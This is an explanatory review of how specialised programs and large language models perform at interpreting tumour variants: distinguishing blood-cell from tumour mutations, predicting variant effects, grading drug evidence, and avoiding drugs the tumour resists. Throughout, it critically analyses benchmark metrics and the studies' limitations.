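The NRAS figure means that about one in 14 NRAS variants found in plasma is a blood-cell mutation. A patient with colorectal cancer who has such a variant could miss the benefit that panitumumab gave to patients without RAS mutations in the PRIME trial.

Sequencing the white blood cells solves most of the problem. For laboratories that don't do this, researchers have built programs that predict whether a variant came from the tumour or from blood cells. *plasmaCHORD* (Canzoniero, Rabizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 426 variants, using features of the DNA fragments, the variant and the patient. On 1,418 variants from 114 other patients, the program reached an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.90. This means it had a 90% chance of scoring a random tumour variant higher than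 a random blood-cell variant, compared with 50% for random guessing. *An artificial intelligence-based model for prediction of clonal hematopoiesis variants* (Arango-Argoty, Haghighi and colleagues, 2025) describes MetaCH, a similar open-source program from AstraZeneca.

### Language models on the same tasks

In *Large language models for tumor genomic interpretation*, presented at the AACR's annual meeting in April 2026, Yu, Darmofal and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven language models sort variants without special training. The models date from 2024 or 2025 and have all been superseded. To test whether the models could tell tumour mutations from blood-cell mutations, they used 54,807 samples from 37,179 patients whose tumour and blood had both been sequenced, so the origin of each mutation was known. They excluded inherited variants. To test whether the models could tell oncogenic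 from benign variants, they used 13,470 variants from 10,489 patients, with OncoKB as the reference. They also tested whether the models could identify which of 34 cancer types a patient had from the tumour's genetic profile, using data from 97,074 patients. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| System | Oncogenic or benign | Tumour or blood cell | Cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialised program | 0.90 (AlphaMissense) | 0.98 (MetaCH) | 0.57 (GDD-ENS) |
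| o3-mini | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| MedGemma (medical model) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the language models performed comparably to the specialised programs on all three tasks. That is too generous. For a two-way decision,

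F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of variants correctly flagged, FP the number wrongly flagged and FN the number missed. If the scores in the table use this form, AlphaMissense made about 22 errors for every 100 oncogenic variants it correctly flagged. The best language model, o3-mini, made 44, and GPT-4o made 67. The models may also have read parts of OncoKB during training, which would flatter them on this task.

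The gap on the blood-cell task looks small, but F1 can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of the variants came from the tumour, a program that always answered "tumour" would score 0.95 and report every blood-cell mutation as a tumour mutation. The abstract doesn't give the proportions. The share of blood-cell mutations that a model catches matters most for patients, and F1 does not measure it.

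Pairing GPT-5 with GDD-ENS, a program trained to recognise cancer types, improved performance by an average of 20% and made it more robust across hospitals. This matters because the right drug can depend on the cancer type, as with vemurafenib.

### Predicting mutations from a microscope slide

Some programs try to predict gene status without sequencing. They learn from images of biopsies with known mutations, because a mutation can slightly change how cells look and are arranged. Image analysis is much faster and cheaper than sequencing, and it could help patients whose biopsy is too small to yield enough DNA.

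False negatives are the main concern. If 150 of 1,000 lung cancer patients have an EGFR mutation and the program misses 10% of them, it misses 15 patients. If the hospital sequences only the tumours that the program flags, those patients will not learn that osimertinib could help them. If it sequences every tumour and uses the program only to decide which samples go first, they wait a little longer for their results. Lowering the program's threshold can reduce the misses, but the hospital then has to sequence more tumours without the mutation, which reduces the savings.

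### What an effect score means

An effect predictor such as AlphaMissense can give a score between 0 and 1 to a real tumour mutation that no laboratory has studied. *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense* (2023) describes adapting the protein-structure program AlphaFold and tuning it on variant frequencies. A variant that many healthy individuals carry is unlikely to do much damage. A high score therefore means that the change resembles those that natural selection removes, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the variant is driving this patient's cancer.

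To turn a score into evidence, researchers choose a threshold and count how many known variants exceed it:

likelihood ratio = share of harmful variants above the threshold / share of harmless variants above the threshold

Suppose 80% of harmful variants and 10% of harmless ones score above the threshold. A score above the threshold then has a likelihood ratio of 80% divided by 10%, or 8. If a doctor thought beforehand that a variant had a 10% chance of being harmful, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, or a 47% chance. A score below the threshold has a likelihood ratio of 20% divided by 90%, or 0.22, which lowers the chance from 10% to about 2%.

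Geneticists who classify inherited variants share a scale for likelihood ratios. A ratio of about 2 counts as supporting evidence, about 4 as moderate and about 19 as strong. A ratio of 8 is moderate, so geneticists would want further evidence, such as a laboratory experiment or a family history, before calling a variant harmful.

The weak point is the choice of harmless variants. If these are easy to recognise, the ratio is too high and the score seems more convincing than it should.

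### The tests at Memorial Sloan Kettering

Researchers at Memorial Sloan Kettering have used tumour data to test tools that predict the effects of mutations. Tran's doctoral dissertation (2024), *Methods for Clinical Feature Abstraction and Driver Mutation Annotations Improve Utility*, covered 11 of these predictors. Tran, Fong and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 14 in *AI cancer driver mutation predictions are valid in real-world data*. They reported that about 80% of the mutations found in 160,969 cancer patients were variants of uncertain significance according to OncoKB, which shows the need for such predictors.

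One study first tested whether the predictors could recognise known cancer drivers. The positive examples were 8,033 mutations that OncoKB lists as oncogenic, and the negative examples were 7,474 inherited variants that at least 1% of people carry and that have no known medical effect. AlphaMissense performed best, with an AUC of 0.98. The predictors were better at spotting drivers in tumour suppressors than in oncogenes, because mutations that break a protein are easier to recognise than those that activate one.

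Common inherited variants are easy negative examples, though, because AlphaMissense was trained on variant frequencies to treat common variants as harmless. Few of a tumour's passenger mutations are common in the population. When the researchers instead used tumour mutations that OncoKB lists as neutral for the negative examples, AlphaMissense's AUC fell to 0.80, still the best of the group. The true figure may be a little higher, because databases can wrongly list a driver as neutral if the experiments behind the entry were incomplete.

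The drop in AUC from 0.98 to 0.80 is larger than it looks. A rough conversion assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless variants form two bell curves of equal width, and sets the threshold to catch 80% of the harmful ones. An AUC of 0.98 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 41, and an AUC of 0.80 to a ratio of about 2.2. If a variant had a 10% chance of being a driver before scoring, a high score raises that chance to 82% in the first case and 20% in the second. Changing only the comparison group, with the same program and the same mutations, weakens the evidence from strong to barely supporting on the geneticists' scale.

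The researchers then looked at the uncertain variants, using the survival of 7,965 lung cancer patients at their own hospital and 977 elsewhere. In both groups, patients with variants in the tumour suppressors KEAP1 and SMARCA4 that predictors flagged as harmful died sooner than patients with variants flagged as benign. This is good evidence, because survival does not depend on what OncoKB's curators had read. Yu and colleagues later found the same pattern for GPT-5's classifications of KEAP1 variants.

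Other tools outperformed AlphaMissense on some tests. On KEAP1, two much older tools, SIFT and PolyPhen-2, better separated patients with good and bad prospects. Flagged variants also tended to sit where the protein binds other molecules, and this pattern was strongest for VARITY. Tran and colleagues advise users to compare predictors on the task they care about.

Errors in the variant list probably affected these tests too. Most of the hospitals that contributed data had sequenced only the tumour, so some of the "uncertain mutations" may be rare inherited variants. Predictors would easily classify many of these as harmless.

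### From a damaged protein to a useful drug

A damage score gives doctors only part of the information they need about a mutation, because a mutation can damage a protein that the cancer does not need. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that AlphaMissense does not distinguish driver mutations from passenger mutations or take the disease into account.

DNA repair genes are a good test because damage there can leave traces in the rest of the tumour's DNA. Yazaki, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaMissense for Identifying Pathogenic Missense Mutations in DNA Damage Repair Genes*, looked for these traces in patients at the same hospital. They compared mutations that AlphaMissense newly flagged as harmful with known harmful mutations and those classed as benign.

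In BRCA1, BRCA2 and two related genes, the flags were often right. Among tumours that had lost both working copies of the gene, the DNA pattern of failed repair appeared in 67% of those with a newly flagged mutation, 62% of those with a known harmful mutation and 35% of those with a benign one. The new flags therefore did as well as known harmful mutations, but only 18 patients had a newly flagged mutation. The method also clearly gives false positives, since a third of the tumours with benign mutations showed the pattern. In a second set, 46% of 13 tumours with new flags had the pattern, compared with 83% of those with known harmful mutations.

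One patient with ovarian cancer had an inherited BRCA1 variant, D96E, that AlphaMissense flagged but OncoKB still lists as uncertain. She took a PARP inhibitor after chemotherapy, and five years later the cancer had not come back. One case can't prove that the drug was responsible, but a rule that ignored all uncertain variants would have excluded her from the treatment.

AlphaMissense performed poorly on mutations in POLE, a gene whose protein copies DNA and corrects its own mistakes. Some POLE mutations disable the correction but not the copying, and the tumour then collects so many mutations that immunotherapy often works very well. AlphaMissense flagged new POLE mutations as harmful in 279 patients, but only 2 of them had the expected high number of mutations and the matching DNA pattern. One of the two received immunotherapy, and the cancer disappeared and did not return for more than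 three years. Doctors who took the flag as a reason to give immunotherapy would have been misled in 277 of the 279 cases.

Many of the other 277 mutations may well damage the protein. Yazaki and colleagues suggest that AlphaMissense recognises a complete loss of function better than a selective one, and the drug depends on the protein losing only its correction function.

For a PARP inhibitor, it also matters whether the tumour still has a healthy copy of the gene. A damaging BRCA2 mutation may have no effect if the second copy still works, and AlphaMissense scores don't show whether it does. The researchers had to exclude patients with one working copy before the pattern in the BRCA genes made sense. Software that recommends a PARP inhibitor based only on a harmful BRCA2 variant doesn't account for the second copy.

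### What recalibration can and cannot fix

The same score can mean different things in different genes, as with POLE and BRCA1. To try to correct for this, researchers recalibrate the score for a single gene. They take variants in that gene whose effects are known, count how many harmful and harmless ones exceed each score, and calculate a likelihood ratio. After recalibration, a score that looked like strong evidence may turn out to be weak evidence.

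Recalibration makes the score reflect its uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't make the predictor any better at ranking variants within the gene. If the harmless variants in POLE score as high as the ones that matter, no threshold will separate them, and recalibration can at best bring the likelihood ratio down to about 1, so that doctors know to ignore the score.

Adding information can improve the ranking. Tran and colleagues trained a model that combines 11 predictors, including some designed for cancer. Its AUC of 0.998 was higher than AlphaMissense's by 0.034 in tumour suppressors and 0.055 in oncogenes. But they again used the easy negatives, and they counted common mutations repeatedly, so the same mutation may have appeared in both the training and test data. The model performed less well on genes that were not in its training data.

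Having few known variants to test a threshold on is a problem for rarely studied genes, where doctors have the least other evidence to go on. Suppose a gene has only 10 variants known to be harmless, and none scores above the threshold. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 26% (using a one-sided 95% limit). If the threshold catches 80% of the harmful variants, researchers can be confident only that the likelihood ratio is above 3. With 100 known harmless variants and no false positives, they could be confident that it is above 27.

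Ancestry may also affect the scores. AlphaMissense was trained on population databases, so a harmless variant that is common only in a poorly sampled group could look rare and be scored too high. It is unclear whether this happens often enough to matter. The survival tests on lung cancer patients can't show this for every group, since only 338 of the 7,965 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering (4.2%) identified as Hispanic.

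The most direct remedy is to collect more variants with known effects. Laboratories can now make nearly every single-letter change in a stretch of a gene and measure what each one does to living cells. Researchers have done this for important parts of BRCA1 and BRCA2. In the BRCA2 work, which Yazaki and colleagues cite, they reclassified only about 4% of the uncertain variants in the public database ClinVar as harmful and most of the rest as benign. A predictor that flags a much larger share of uncertain variants in a similar gene as harmful probably raises many false alarms.

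## Errors in grading the evidence behind a mutation

Even if a mutation is real and damages a protein, a person or program still has to grade the evidence that a drug will help. A good justification names the studies, describes what they found in patients or cells, and explains why they don't support a higher grade.

A one-level difference in evidence grade can decide whether a patient hears about a drug. *Molecular profile of residual triple-negative breast cancer* used Roche's interpretation software and counted variants down to AMP tier II-C as actionable, but not those in II-D. If a program wrongly moves a variant with only laboratory evidence from II-D to II-C, a drug appears beside it in the report.

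In a test in Taiwan, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 made a larger mistake with the variant NTRK1 Q570*. GPT-4o gave it CIViC level B and Llama 3.1 gave it level A, although no evidence suggests that the variant activates the protein. When NTRK1 fuses with another gene, the resulting protein can drive a cancer, and drugs such as larotrectinib often work very well. Q570* instead introduces a stop signal, marked by the asterisk, that ends the protein at position 570, before most of the part that larotrectinib blocks.

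| Grade for NTRK1 Q570* | What an oncologist would probably do |
|---|---|
| Unknown significance (correct) | Ignore it when choosing a drug |
| D: laboratory evidence | Ignore it, or look for a trial |
| B: clinical evidence | Take it to a tumour board and perhaps request larotrectinib |
| A: established link | Prescribe larotrectinib |

### The test in Taiwan

Lin, Kao and colleagues (2025) ran the test in *Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5*, using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. In November 2024 they downloaded 625 entries from OncoKB and 4,426 from CIViC. They gave the models the gene, alteration and cancer type from each entry and asked for the evidence level. They also took 10,506 variants from the reports of 612 patients at their own hospital who had been tested with FoundationOne, a commercial tumour test. For these variants, they scored only whether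 the models could separate clinically relevant variants from unknown ones. They asked the models each question 100 times.

The last column of the table gives the score of a program that always returns the most common answer.

| Source of the correct answers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OncoKB levels | 34% | 31% | 33% | 29% (Level 1) |
| CIViC levels | 19% | 12% | 25% | 35% (level C) |
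| FoundationOne, relevant or unknown | 73% | 50% | 57% | 50% (unknown) |

On OncoKB the models barely beat the fixed answer, and on CIViC all three did worse than it.

Some of the errors arose because the questions didn't name the drug. KRAS G12C in colorectal cancer, for example, is Level 1 or R1 depending on the drug, so both answers can be right. Another problem is that each CIViC entry grades the finding of a single paper. The models could give up to three levels per question, but GPT-4o gave only one for 97% of the CIViC questions.

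This weakens the paper's best-known finding, that language models overrate evidence. On CIViC, all three models tended to raise level B entries to A, and level C entries to B or A. But if CIViC has one level A entry for a variant in a given cancer and nine entries from weaker studies, a model that answers A every time correctly grades the best evidence for the patient, yet scores 10% and appears to overrate the evidence nine times.

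The FoundationOne test avoids this problem. On that test, Llama and Qwen often labelled unknown variants as relevant. GPT-4o mostly made the opposite error. It correctly identified 94% of the unknown variants but missed nearly half of the relevant ones, giving about 310 false alarms and 2,500 misses. Some of the misses may be harmless, because FoundationOne also lists known drivers that no drug targets.

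Asking a model the same question repeatedly does little to expose its errors. On CIViC, the models gave the same answer to most questions in more than 90 of 100 runs, and this was true even of Llama, which was right only 12% of the time. On OncoKB, GPT-4o and Llama changed their answers more often. Turning off randomness in Llama's output made it perfectly consistent but raised its accuracy only from 31% to 33%.

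Agreement between different models was more informative, but only on the easier FoundationOne task. When all three agreed on a FoundationOne variant, as they did for 26% of those variants, they were right 97% of the time, compared with 43% when they agreed on an OncoKB level.

### Better prompts and added data

Lin and colleagues also gave Qwen a more detailed prompt that described its role as an expert assistant and the expected answer format. Accuracy rose from 57% to 72% on FoundationOne, but fell from 33% to 30% on OncoKB and from 25% to 17% on CIViC. The new prompt made Qwen more cautious, and it called nearly half of the relevant variants unknown. The OncoKB and CIViC sets contain no unknown variants, so every "unknown" answer there was wrong.

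Retrieval means fetching documents or database entries and giving them to the model before it answers. With retrieval of CIViC entries and FDA approval notices, Qwen's accuracy on FoundationOne rose from 57% to 66%. The detailed prompt achieved a larger gain without any new data. The researchers didn't test retrieval on the OncoKB or CIViC levels, so the study doesn't show whether it makes the grading itself more accurate.

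### Newer models

Lin, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Source vs Proprietary GPT Models for Cancer Variant Interpretation*, repeated the FoundationOne test with two open models from OpenAI. The larger, gpt-oss 120b, scored 77%, compared with 73% for GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on whether a variant is a driver, not on how good the evidence for a drug is. There seems to be no published test of the strongest 2026 models on OncoKB or CIViC evidence levels.

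The closest evidence comes from inherited variants. In ClinGen, a US-funded programme, expert panels classify these variants and record their reasons. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on papers that ClinGen's experts had used. The models had to decide whether the laboratory experiments showed that a variant was harmful or harmless, and rate the strength of the evidence on a four-step scale.

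When o4-mini made a decision, it got the direction of the evidence right 96% of the time. But both models got the strength of the evidence right only about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Strength depends on how well the laboratory validated its experiment, and papers often put those details in figures or supplements. *VarLitBench and VarLitAgent for Benchmarking and Automating LLM-Assisted Functional Evidence Curation* describes a similar test that also included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the models still had difficulty grading strength.

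Tasks with several steps are harder still. *VariantBench* tests AI agents on the evidence for how inherited variants affect patients' responses to drugs. The agents got more than 60% of individual steps right but completed only 13.6% of the chains of linked questions without a mistake. At 60% per step, four steps in a row would all succeed about 13% of the time if errors were independent.

Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, in July 2026 on a separate benchmark also called *VariantBench*. Those two had the highest pass rate, 42.1%. Most of the tasks involve analysing sequencing data, so the pass rate is a poor measure of how well the models grade evidence.

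### Checking the reasons as well as the grade

A model can assign the right evidence level for a bad reason, and a doctor who relies on its explanation may make a mistake with a later patient. Three benchmarks from 2025 score the explanation as well as the level.

CIViC-Fact tests whether a model can tell if a paper supports a claim about a cancer variant. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking*, Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues (2025) gave models a claim and passages of text, and asked whether the text supported the claim, refuted it or didn't contain enough information to decide. GPT-4.1 was right 74% of the time and Gemini 2.5 72%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on this task, reached 89%.

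Expert annotators agreed with each other only 78% of the time. The trained model scored higher, perhaps partly because the researchers created many of the test's false claims automatically, for example by replacing a disease with a broader or narrower term. A model can learn to spot such changes.

The explanations contained more serious mistakes. Experts found major errors in 14% of GPT-4.1's explanations. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote that a paper's researchers had tested ibuprofen, but only the claim mentioned the drug. In another case, Gemini caught an error in a paper that gave a variant as S80I in one place. It used the three-letter DNA code to work out that the variant should have been S80N.

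Reisle's group also checked 90 randomly chosen CIViC entries, including some that editors had not yet accepted, and found errors in 7 (7.8%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 15%). Some model answers marked wrong for disagreeing with CIViC may therefore be correct, but too few to explain the low scores in Lin's test.

*CGBench* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) uses ClinGen's expert assessments of inherited variants to test AI models. In one task, eight models received a paper, a variant and one of the criteria that experts use to judge evidence, and had to decide whether the paper met the criterion. Experts had decided that the criterion was met in 43% of cases, but several models answered "met" about two thirds of the time.

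GPT-4o, which had the best overall score on this task, recognised 80% of the criteria that were met but also accepted 56% of those that were not. When it answered "met", the chance that this was right was

0.43 × 0.80 / (0.43 × 0.80 + 0.57 × 0.56) ≈ 0.52

so its answer raised the probability only from 43% to about 52%. This is better evidence of overrating than the CIViC levels, because the models had the paper in front of them and the question was specific.

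Queen and colleagues then looked at cases from another task in which GPT-4o had chosen the correct evidence category. Its explanation matched the experts' only 49% of the time, though this rose to 70% when the prompt included 30 worked examples. Another language model judged whether the explanations matched, and it sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

The third benchmark, also called *VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025), gave models data on 100 inherited variants, such as how common each is in the population. The models had to judge five criteria, choose one of five labels from benign to pathogenic, and explain why. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right label about half the time. Claude 3 Opus was right 21% of the time, about the same as guessing.

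GPT-4o and Gemini cited the relevant numbers in more than 95% of their explanations, and Claude in 42%. This score measures only whether the numbers appear, so a model can score well without using them correctly.

The benchmark's answer key is also questionable. It labels 20 variants "pathogenic", but under the guideline the benchmark follows, its criteria can never add up to more than "likely pathogenic". GPT-4o called most of these variants "likely pathogenic", which counted as a mistake but may have been the better answer.

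### Invented and misread citations

The researchers supplied the text in CGBench and CIViC-Fact, so those tests can show whether a model misreads a paper but not whether it invents one. The clearest figures on invented papers come from other fields of medicine. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that, in neurocritical care, 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok were fabricated. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine AI systems on surgical information. Grok 3 invented 34% of its references, but five systems, including ChatGPT-5 Think and Grok 4, invented none.

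A real paper can mislead more than an invented one because it passes a quick check. Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4.0, a 2023-era model, for treatment recommendations in 20 tumour board cases from 2021 (*Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0*). Its recommendations relied on weaker evidence more often than the board's did.

For a patient with rectal cancer and nine mutations, the model suggested EGFR inhibitors such as cetuximab because of the EGFR variant E758K. But the paper it cited is about a different EGFR mutation, which makes colorectal cancer resistant to cetuximab. The model also suggested drugs for the patient's ALK and JAK1 variants with no evidence on those exact variants. Its reasons didn't mention the patient's POLE variant, P286R, one of the POLE mutations known to make tumours respond to immunotherapy. The researchers published this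 case because the model's three answers to it were the most consistent of all 20 cases.

Checking a citation usually requires reading the whole paper. Reisle and colleagues found that 61% of the clinically relevant claims in CIViC depend on details missing from the abstract.

### Why the models make these mistakes

Researchers have tested some of the likely causes of these errors, including missing information. One criterion in Basharat's benchmark is whether a public database already lists the same protein change as harmful. All three models scored about zero on this criterion without that information. When the prompt supplied it, GPT-4o and Gemini scored almost perfectly, but Claude 3 Opus hardly improved. In the drug-response benchmark, supplying the relevant papers raised scores by 20 points.

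But models can misjudge evidence even when they are given the papers. In CGBench, they had the full text and still accepted most of the unmet criteria as met.

Another problem is that papers name the same variant in different ways. Saadat and Fellay's models failed to find the right variant in 26–30% of cases. The researchers had told the models to give no answer when unsure, because crediting an experiment to the wrong variant would be dangerous.

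Confusing a gene with a specific variant is a plausible cause of grading errors, but the evidence comes from individual cases, and nobody has counted how often it happens. In one case, both models treated NTRK1 Q570* like a fusion. In another, all three models in Lin's test treated MSH6 K1358fs*2 as disabling a DNA repair gene, which would make immunotherapy a reasonable choice. The variant is probably harmless, because it is fairly common in the population and removes only two amino acids from the end of the protein.

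Llama and Qwen graded KRAS G12C in lung cancer as Level 3A, when it should have been Level 1. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge of drug approvals was outdated, but for Llama this explanation is weaker than it seems. The FDA approved the first drug for this mutation in 2021, and Llama's training data runs to December 2023, so the approval was almost certainly in that data and the model failed to use it. Models will still make errors about drugs approved after their training data ends.

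The least tested explanation is that the published literature is skewed. Reisle and colleagues note that negative findings are less common than positive ones, both in CIViC and in scientific publications generally. A model trained on this literature would have far more training data about drugs that worked than about drugs that failed, which could explain why it tends to overrate evidence. To test this, researchers could compare the model's evidence ratings for variants whose failed trials were published with its ratings for similar variants whose failed trials were not.

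## Recommending drugs that the tumour resists

Chronic myeloid leukaemia usually begins when two chromosomes swap pieces and join the gene ABL1 to another gene, BCR. The joined gene produces a protein that makes white blood cells multiply. The drug imatinib blocks this protein by filling the pocket where it binds ATP, the molecule that fuels it. The threonine at position 315 of the protein helps hold the drug in place. In some patients, a mutation called T315I replaces this threonine with isoleucine, and imatinib can no longer bind. Second-generation drugs fail for the same reason.

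Ponatinib still works against T315I because a triple bond between two of its carbon atoms lets it fit against the isoleucine, according to *Synergistic effect of asciminib with reduced doses of ponatinib*. *Ponatinib after failure of second‐generation tyrosine kinase inhibitor* describes deep and lasting responses to the drug in the PACE trial, whose patients had T315I or disease that had resisted second-generation drugs.

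A doctor who chooses a drug by gene alone could give imatinib, the standard drug for ABL1, to a patient whose T315I variant resists it. Software that matches drugs to genes would make the same mistake. Language models may be prone to it too, because far more has been written about ABL1 and imatinib than about T315I. Overrating weak evidence gives a patient a drug that might not work, but with T315I, curators have already recorded that imatinib fails.

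### How the test works

In November 2026, Ashrafi and Daneshjou of Stanford University published the largest test of this mistake, *From Mutation to Medication*. They collected 1,464 resistance cases from five knowledge bases. Each case combines a variant, a cancer type and a drug that the curators list as failing. CKB supplied 998 cases, CIViC 312, the Cancer Genome Interpreter (CGI) 113, OncoKB 21 and the Molecular Oncology Almanac 20. The researchers also took sensitive cases from the same sources, in which the variant makes the drug more likely to work. They graded the evidence for each case from A (approved or in guidelines) to D (laboratory only).

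Entries marked "resistant" need checking before they are used in a test. When the researchers extracted them automatically, ponatinib appeared as a drug to avoid in patients with the T315I mutation, and the PARP inhibitor olaparib as a drug to avoid in patients with BRCA1 mutations, the patients it is meant for. The olaparib entry concerns a secondary BRCA1 mutation, but the curators had put that condition in the free text. The test would have marked down a model that correctly recommended olaparib.

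Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore dropped resistance entries that named a gene without a particular variant, and entries whose description contained a word such as "secondary", "acquired", "compound" or "reversion". This cut CKB's list from 1,731 cases to 998, CGI's from 226 to 113 and the Almanac's from 88 to 20. CIViC lost none. A program applied the rules by matching text patterns, and nobody checked the remaining cases by hand, so the number of faulty cases still in the test is unknown.

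Each model then received a short vignette about a 62-year-old with metastatic cancer. The vignette gave the type of cancer, one alteration and the drug that a tumour board was considering. The model had to judge whether the drug was clinically actionable for that alteration, based on evidence for the specific alteration and not for the gene in general. The possible answers were "strongly recommend", "consider", "insufficient evidence" and "do not recommend", and the first two count as endorsement.

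The vignette leaves out earlier treatment, the patient's general fitness and the other options still open, all of which an oncologist would want to know. "Consider" might be a fair answer for a patient who has no standard options left and could join a trial, especially if the evidence of resistance comes from a single experiment on cells. "Strongly recommend" is much harder to defend for a drug that curators list as ineffective.

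The researchers ran nine models in late August and early September 2026. In October they added GPT-5, which they tested only on the CIViC cases. Most of the ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

### Why the raw rates mislead

On the CIViC cases, the models endorsed between 21.8% and 81.4% of the drugs that should fail. These rates need to be read alongside the rates for drugs that should work. The model with the highest rate, Alibaba's small Qwen 2.5 7B, also endorsed 82.3% of the drugs that should work. It endorsed about four in five drugs regardless of the variant, so its 81.4% doesn't measure whether the variant influenced its answers. A model that rejected every drug would score 0% but would never identify a drug that works.

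The researchers' solution was to compare resistant and sensitive cases that share a gene and an evidence level. For each such group, they subtracted the share of resistance cases that the model endorsed from the share of sensitive cases that it endorsed. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to groups with more resistance cases:

matched difference = Σ n × (sensitive share endorsed − resistance share endorsed) / Σ n

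Here n is the number of resistance cases in the group. A model that ignores the variant scores about 0, and a perfect model scores 100. The table shows invented results for one model on two genes.

| Invented group | Resistance cases endorsed | Sensitive cases endorsed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene X, level B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 70 points |
| Gene Y, level C | 15 of 30 (50%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 points |

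The matched difference is (10 × 70 + 30 × 10) / 40 = 25 points. Without matching, the gap would have been 37.5 points, with the model endorsing 24 of 30 sensitive cases (80%) and 17 of 40 resistance cases (42.5%). The larger figure overstates how well the model distinguishes the two groups, because most of the sensitive cases involve gene X, on which it does well, and most of the resistance cases involve gene Y, on which it performs close to chance.

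MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, scored 23.0 points when the researchers matched cases only by evidence level. When they also matched by gene, its score fell to 4.1, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of its apparent skill was probably a tendency to endorse drugs for some genes more than for others.

### Which models could tell the difference

The table gives the results for the CIViC cases, with the best matched difference at the top.

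| Model | "Strongly recommend", resistance cases | All endorsements, resistance cases | All endorsements, sensitive cases | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.5% | 23.7% | 70.1% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.9% | 21.8% | 68.2% | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.8% | 29.5% | 69.4% | 35.9 |
| o4-mini | 13.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% | 29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.8% | 44.6% | 79.4% | 23.0 |
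| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 35.3% | 71.1% | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 54.2% | 79.9% | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.4% | 72.4% | 86.8% | 5.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 26.3% | 34.6% | 58.9% | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.2% | 81.4% | 82.3% | −2.1 |

The bottom three models' scores are consistent with being unable to tell resistance from sensitivity. GPT-5 and o4-mini endorsed the drug in the same share of resistance cases, but GPT-5 endorsed more of the drugs that should work, and its matched difference is about 10 points higher. In the original nine-model test, OpenAI's GPT-4 models trailed Anthropic's and Google's models. Adding GPT-5 closed that gap, so the gap probably had more to do with the models' age than with who made them.

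Claude Opus 5 might have done better with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The researchers ran both Claude models without it.

The order of the table depends heavily on a measure that Ashrafi and Daneshjou chose after they had seen the result of their preregistered test. That test compared the models' answers for resistant and sensitive variants paired with the same gene and drug. The researchers' plan, written before they ran any model, made endorsement the main outcome. After analysing half the genes, they changed the main outcome to strong recommendations, because an answer of "consider" is not always a mistake. They then ran the test on the half they had held back, which contained 243 cases per model. Only three of nine models strongly recommended significantly fewer drugs in resistance cases: Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini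 2.5 Flash. On the original outcome, endorsement, five of the nine did significantly better on resistance cases. The researchers call the result "null-to-weak" and say that the test was too small.

The matched difference was chosen later, so it can't confirm anything by itself. On the held-back genes alone, Claude Opus 5 still scored 37.5, close to its overall score, but GPT-4.1 fell from 21.8 to 6.3. The gap between the best and worst models is therefore believable, but the order of those in the middle is not. Claude Haiku 4.5 swapped places with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o just from repeating the questions with some randomness switched on.

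Each patient gets one answer, which is less stable than an average. When the researchers asked four of the models about each resistance case three times, the verdicts agreed in 76% to 89% of cases. Asking GPT-4o again would have changed its verdict in about one case in four.

### "Strongly recommend" and "consider"

GPT-4o endorsed the drug in more than half of the resistance cases, but nearly always with "consider". Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed far fewer drugs, but most of its endorsements were "strongly recommend". Of the 312 drugs that should fail, GPT-4o strongly recommended 18, compared with 37 for GPT-5, 65 for Gemini and 71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If doctors acted only on strong recommendations, GPT-4o would cause less harm than three models that rank above it in the table.

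How often a strong recommendation is wrong also depends on how often boards consider drugs that the tumour resists. The test does not measure this share, but suppose it is 5%. Claude Opus 5 strongly recommends 4.5% of the drugs that the tumour resists and 40.7% of the suitable drugs, so about 6 of every 1,000 strong recommendations would be for a drug that the tumour resists. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly recommends 22.8% and 59.6% respectively, so its figure would be about 20 of every 1,000.

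Among the small models, MedGemma answered "do not recommend" in only 1% of resistance cases and Qwen in only 2.2%. MedGemma mostly answered "insufficient evidence", which is safer than an endorsement but doesn't warn the doctor that the drug is known to fail. In more than a quarter of the cases, MedGemma strongly recommended the drug.

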